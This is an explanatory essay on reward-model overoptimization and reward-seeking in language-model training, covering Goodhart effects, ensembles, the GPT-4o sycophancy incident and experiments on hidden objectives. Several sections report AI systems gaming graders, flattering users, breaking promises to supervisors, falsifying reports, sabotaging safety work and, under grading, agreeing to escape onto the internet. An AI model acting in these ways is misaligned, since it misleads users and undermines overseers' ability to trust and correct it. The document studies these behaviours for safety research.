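A KL limit restricts how much more often a policy can produce rare responses. Whether this protects quality depends partly on how quickly errors in the proxy score become rarer as they get larger. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, yet be no better than that policy.

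Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² for any t above 1. A policy could write responses that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases and behave normally otherwise. This would raise the average score by about 20 points at a KL divergence of 0.08. If it wrote responses that score above a million in one of every 100,000 cases, the average would rise by the same 20 points at a KL divergence of 0.00015. If scores followed a standard bell curve, raising the average by 20 points would require a KL divergence of at least 200.

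The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also used a program to search for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best string it found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only a few hundredths of a point. Later reward models may have heavier tails, and the proof shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, not that training would find them.

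If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. But the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality. The worked example has no heavy tail, since no score is above 2, but best-of-N still does great damage because the most overrated responses are also the worst.

### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

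Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks perfectly is always the best choice. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores also matter. A policy learns by comparing the scores of the responses it writes, and if those scores are almost equal, each update changes it very little.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these gaps by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. The paper proves that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, this lower bound on training time increases tenfold.

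The researchers then trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, all scaled to a common range. One ranked responses perfectly because they had built it from the gold model's scores, narrowing the gaps but keeping the order. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary proxies, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy's gold score more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one proxy worked better than training directly on the gold score.

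Accuracy mattered more as training continued. Policies trained on proxies stopped improving sooner, and their gold scores sometimes fell. After one epoch, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a measure combining variance and accuracy. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model differed between policies, because a reward model that clearly separates one policy's likely responses may give almost equal scores to another policy's likely responses.

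The perfectly accurate model and the gold model rank every response in the same order, so a coherence test would give identical results for both. But policies trained on them learn at different speeds.

### Rubric graders have the same problem

When a language model grades responses against a written rubric, the reward is often the weighted share of the criteria that a response meets. This is again one number per response, and a policy can learn to raise it without writing better answers. For example, if every rubric includes "well-organized", a policy may learn to start every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the answer says.

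Yang, Guo and colleagues observed this in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026). They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so they used it only for these checks.

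In the medical run with the largest model, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from about 67% to 46%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges would shift one curve up or down, but it could not make the curves move in opposite directions. The stronger judge's own errors may also have changed during training, but the researchers also found that the trained model's answers had become more uniform and template-like.

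Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut works every time. On the scientific questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50% to 57%. Even with half the criteria left out, the score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric.

### Limiting the damage

KL penalties are the most common safeguard, but the experimental evidence for them is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was no higher than without it, though they noted that this might depend on their training settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a KL penalty could prevent the decline on its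 own, but only when it was so strong that it also prevented much of the improvement.

Coste and colleagues got better results from an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response. They trained five proxies on the same data from different random starting points, and in some experiments they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. With best-of-N, the gold score did not decline up to N = 12,500 when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. It still declined with the plain average when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can raise the average. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

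In reinforcement learning, those two conservative methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. This penalty was a twentieth of the one a single reward model needed, and it didn't noticeably reduce performance. Ensembles can also require fairly little compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output heads did about as well as three separate reward models.

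An ensemble of reward models helps only when its members make different mistakes. Taking the lowest of five scores would reject a flawed response that only one model overrated, but a response that all five overrated would still rank at the top. Shared mistakes are likely when the reward models have the same training data and base model. Christian and colleagues found that a base model's biases can persist through extensive reward training.

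Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious way to use a single reward model, which they call pessimism. Their method gives each response a probability of

starting probability × max(0, (r − λ)/γ).

Here r is the score, γ sets the degree of caution, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's boost grows in proportion to its score above λ, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty, so an extreme score has much less influence.

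In the worked example, setting γ to 0.1 makes λ about 0.56. Ordinary responses that score below λ never appear, and flawed responses become about 14 times as likely, making up 1.4% of the output. The average true value is about 0.77. With a KL penalty weak enough to select ordinary responses just as good as these, the ideal policy would return a flawed response about 85% of the time.

Best-of-N does better than this pessimistic method if the developer stops at 12 responses, where its average true value is 0.85. But the developer may not know where to stop, and the pessimistic method's average stays near 0.77 however many responses the program draws. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the general case. In one of their tests, on school mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate once N was large, while the pessimistic method held steady. The developer still has to choose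 γ, and a poor choice loses some of the possible gain.

These remedies limit how strongly a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. New comparisons can correct the mistakes themselves, because they cover the kinds of response that the changed policy writes. In the worked example, raters who saw the flawed responses would reject them, and a new reward model could learn to rank them last. If the next such flaw affected only one response in 100,000, best-of-1,000 would have an average true value of about 0.94 instead of −2.79.

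Gao and colleagues estimated from their reinforcement learning curve that spreading the same total movement over k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add b × d × log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the approach over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, though some remained after the fourth, and for most versions the gold score improved more slowly after the third.

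Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was also more reliable, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

Wolf et al. and Coste et al. both used small models, with a gold reward model in place of human raters. With human raters, new comparisons can correct only the mistakes the raters notice. If a flawed response also looks good to them, they will choose it, and the next reward model will learn to rank it highly again.

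## Whether the optimized policy acquires a goal of its own

Unlike a reward model, a policy takes actions, so training it on a reward model's scores could give it a goal that the reward model lacks. Suppose the reward model scored flattery highly. The policy might learn to flatter people out of habit, without any goal. It might adopt a value that fits the scores, such as wanting users to feel good. Or it might learn to aim for high scores, which researchers call reward-seeking, and flatter people only because it expects flattery to score well.

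In training, all three policies could write the same flattering answers. They would differ once circumstances changed:

| What changes | Habit | Value | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers remove the reward model and stop training | Keeps flattering | Keeps trying to make users feel good | Has no score to aim for, unless it expects something else to grade it |
| The policy learns that its grader now prefers blunt answers | Keeps flattering until further training changes its weights | Has no reason of its own to become blunt | Becomes blunt at once |
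| Flattery visibly upsets a user | Flatters anyway | Tries something else | Does whatever it expects the grader to like |

A real policy could mix all of these, or behave one way in conversation and another when it writes code. Only the policies in the last two columns pursue a goal, because a policy that flatters out of habit does so regardless of what the flattery brings about.

### Turner's argument about reward

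In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning usually won't produce policies that mainly want reward. His test is whether an agent that could either get reward or complete the task, but not both, would reliably choose reward. The essay covers policy gradient methods, including PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. These methods use reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations.

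Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it whenever it puts trash in a can. While it does this, its network is processing the trash and the can, so the reward strengthens computations such as "if there is trash straight ahead, pick it up". Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. It has never earned a reward by acting on thoughts about the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press the button more and put away less trash.

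Turner argues that policies selected for getting a lot of reward need not aim at reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals whose aim is to pass on their genes. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward and for reaching red objects.

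Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume very thorough exploration. An algorithm that met the proofs' conditions could force a person to cross the world for cocaine, because the high reward at the end would raise the estimated value of every step on the way there. But a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

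Critics replied that policy gradient methods are only one kind of reinforcement learning. Other systems predict the results of possible actions and choose the best, as AlphaZero does when it searches for winning moves. Predicted reward is much closer to being the aim of these systems. Another critic found the essay's title ambiguous, because the training algorithm can optimize reward even if the policy it produces aims at something else. Turner has since argued that cheating by language models does not refute him, because models that cheat almost always solve a task in an unintended way rather than search for whatever input would maximize the reward.

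Turner also made some large concessions in his essay. He expected intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values concerning reward. He thought a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward, because they would help across different tasks, while a trick for solving mazes helps only with mazes. He had not analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about graders and rewards, so it starts with some thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. On Turner's account, the most direct route to a reward optimizer starts with an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

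### How habits spread with the score

Training can also spread a trait that the reward doesn't target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Suppose each update changes a response's probability by a percentage proportional to how far its reward is above or below the average. Then

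change in the trait's average = η × Cov(trait, reward),

where η is the size of the update and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to earn more reward.

If 10% of a policy's responses are flattering and these score half a point higher on average than the rest, the covariance between flattery and score is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, so flattery becomes more common. If every flattering response scores exactly half a point more than every other response, the policy that maximizes the usual objective with β = 0.25 flatters 45% of the time. The result is the same if the reward model gives no credit for flattery and the flattering responses score higher only because they are more thorough.

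Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked the actual changes in language models trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The equation needs only a number for each response, so it applies in principle whether the number comes from a scalar reward model, an automated test or a rubric.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes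 in the update, taken together, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users scores them 0.4 and 1.0. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.68. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70.

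The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update anyway. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

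A habit is the simplest explanation for the flattery. Training could have made agreeable answers more likely without the model representing users' ratings or trying to earn them. But a model that had come to value users' approval might have behaved the same way, and nothing OpenAI published shows which explanation is right. The remedy fits the table's first row. Dropping the new signal from later training would not have changed weights it had already shaped, so OpenAI had to go back to an older set of weights.

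OpenAI does not say whether it trained a scalar reward model on the ratings. Users did not rate the new answers GPT-4o wrote during training, so a learned model presumably predicted how they would have rated them.

### A model built to please reward models

Researchers at Anthropic created a reward-seeking model on purpose. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues wrote documents claiming that the reward models used in RLHF have 52 odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, leaving the other five out of that second stage.

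The finished model also exploited the remaining five, which it had encountered only in the documents. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this. It had apparently learned, more generally, to do whatever it had read would earn high scores from reward models.

The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what it had learned to do. Three teams discovered its objective, with methods including searching the training data and examining the network's internal features. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data or the weights, did not discover it.

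The experiment shows that a language model can acquire an aim of this kind and extend it to new cases, and that auditors with enough access can sometimes find it. It does not indicate how often ordinary training would produce such an aim, because the researchers gave the model the information about reward models and trained it to act on that information.

The researchers had also made the biases up. The model was trying to score well with learned reward models as the documents described them, and a real one might not have scored the chocolate any higher. A reward-seeking policy's behavior therefore depends on its information about the grader, which can be wrong, so researchers can test for reward-seeking by changing that information.

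### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in a real training run at OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition includes models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to their weights.

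They take two copies of a model and train each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare

The difference is how often one copy uses a style when the grader prefers it, minus how often the other copy uses it when the grader opposes it.

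A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually convert both rates to log-odds first, so that rates near 0% or 100% can be compared with the others.

The method needs conflicting preferences because, in early trials, documents about a single authority failed to show whom a model was trying to please. After reading that European law required a certain style, a model concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want it too. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognize the test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted.

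To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in almost every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader before they trained it.

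They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed much less over the run. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

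In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then break the promise to complete its task. One copy of each checkpoint had read that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and the other that it rewarded honesty. In both cases, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
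|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. At the late checkpoint, the model broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader favored completion. That was close to the rate before any documents, so most of the effect came from reading that the grader favored honesty. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

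The late checkpoint changed its behavior when it learned that the same action would earn a different reward. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of adaptation in an agent, and a frozen reward model lacks it. Such adaptation is better evidence of pursuing a goal than consistent answers to a questionnaire.

The grader in the documents was an automated code grader of the kind used in training with verifiable rewards, so the result concerns automated checking, not a learned scalar reward model. The result also comes from a single run, the tasks were short, and training on the documents could have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues add that a null result from the method may be due to a poor set of documents.

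That warning applies to the first known attempt to repeat the experiment on another model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after training with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too light to produce reward-seeking, the model may not have absorbed the new documents, or the o3 run may have been unusual.

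Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward. Both had learned to cheat by interfering with the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned cheating, so both models had learned something beyond how to interfere with tests, though in Kimi K2.5 this was limited.

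### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, later turned Turner's remark about mazes and sonnets into a quantitative hypothesis. It uses a toy model to compare reasoning about reward with behavior that earns reward in one kind of task. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold cut in the starting probability of reward-seeking.

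As a simpler example, suppose a useful habit starts out 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that scored well in it. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 10,000 times as common. If the 20 rounds are instead spread over 20 kinds of task, each with its own useful habit, then each habit doubles only once. Reward-seeking works on every task, so it doubles 20 times and ends up about 52 times as common as any one habit. In real training, the doubling would not continue indefinitely, because reinforcement weakens once most answers score well.

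In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework, which the researchers checked on several training setups, predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction concerns how training spreads rewards across environments, so it could apply to scalar reward models as well as to automated checks.

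When a scalar reward model scores every kind of conversation, that is a reason to expect the policy to learn a general strategy rather than a narrow one, but it doesn't determine which general strategy the policy learns. A policy could seek reward in every conversation, but an honest wish to help users would also work in most of them, and so would a broad habit of sounding confident.

According to Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, how common a pattern of thinking becomes depends on how strongly the behavior it produces causes that pattern to be selected, and also on how likely the pattern was before training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favor about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

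A policy that sought reward would pose a different danger from one with a long-term plan. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that each copy of a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its own current actions, so the copies generally share no goal, and many could be satisfied with little. This makes them easier to defend against than schemers, AIs that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. According to the post, reward-seekers with far more than human ability would still pose an enormous risk. A reward-seeking policy would be the actor in Turner's argument about graders and would search for whatever the grader overrates.

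### Learning to cheat

A policy can learn to cheat when its reward has loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four games with built-in flaws often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Such cheating could stay confined to the training task or change how the model behaves elsewhere.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments, where automated checks supplied the reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behavior, and sabotage work on AI safety, none of which the training had rewarded. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts restored good behavior in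 chats, but problems remained in tasks where the model acted on its own.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. The misalignment therefore seems to depend on what the cheating meant in context. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn that it is the kind of system that does harmful things, whereas one with permission learns only that cheating is part of the task. Højmark and colleagues regard permission as a partial remedy because it can still generalize in undesirable ways.

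A similar effect occurs without any reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code, after which it gave dangerous advice and named Hitler as its favorite historical figure. Here too, an innocent explanation made a difference, because when a user asked for the insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model could supply it without becoming malicious in general.

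Anthropic found more limited misbehavior in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", on the worst automatically graded environments they could find. It cheated often and inventively on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and placing a visible grader in its environment.

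This looks more like reward-seeking than a general change of values, since the harmful behavior appeared when the model could earn a good grade. It could also be a habit triggered by tasks that look graded. Telling the model that the grader would penalize cheating might distinguish between these explanations, because a habit would probably persist. Nobody has fully explained why this model misbehaved only on graded tasks while MacDiarmid's model also misbehaved elsewhere.

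Good behavior can spread as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes an experiment that added a small amount of reinforcement learning on truthfulness, fairness and similar traits. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone reduced problems in other fields. The reward presumably came from a model acting as judge, because humility and fairness in a conversation are hard to check with rules. A model that had acquired values would be expected to improve this broadly. But a reward-seeker that had learned that graders reward honesty would also do well on the benchmarks, particularly if it could tell it was being tested.

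Low rates of cheating are ambiguous for the same reason. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from 25 scenarios that the security company Gray Swan designed to tempt AI agents. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers did so more than 10% of the time. Developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal, but a model that wanted to please graders would have reason not to cheat in a test for cheating. Behavior outside tests is more informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* found that models that reason a lot about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which a simple account of reward-seeking would not predict.

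### Whether the findings carry over to scalar reward models

Most of the direct evidence for reward-seeking comes from automated checks. Astral Codex Ten reports a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the kind of grader affects what a model learns. A model can break an automated check, but it can only flatter or sway a grader that applies looser standards. Schulman thinks models treat people as the looser kind, so their misbehavior toward people is subtler. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist instead distinguishes reflexes, such as a clickbait style, which carry over from training to ordinary use, from plans worked out over many steps, which mostly don't.

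A scalar reward model returns a number without reasons, and the policy cannot inspect its criteria. A policy that wanted high scores would therefore have to infer what the reward model rewards from what it had read or from past training. Habits can form without this inference, so ordinary training on scalar scores is more likely to produce habits than a goal of scoring well. The GPT-4o update is consistent with this. Anthropic's model with 52 invented biases shows that a policy can make the inference once it has a description to work from. Researchers could test directly whether a policy acquires the goal by applying the method of Højmark and colleagues before and after training on a scalar reward model alone, using documents that describe what the reward model rewards and contrast it with what users want.
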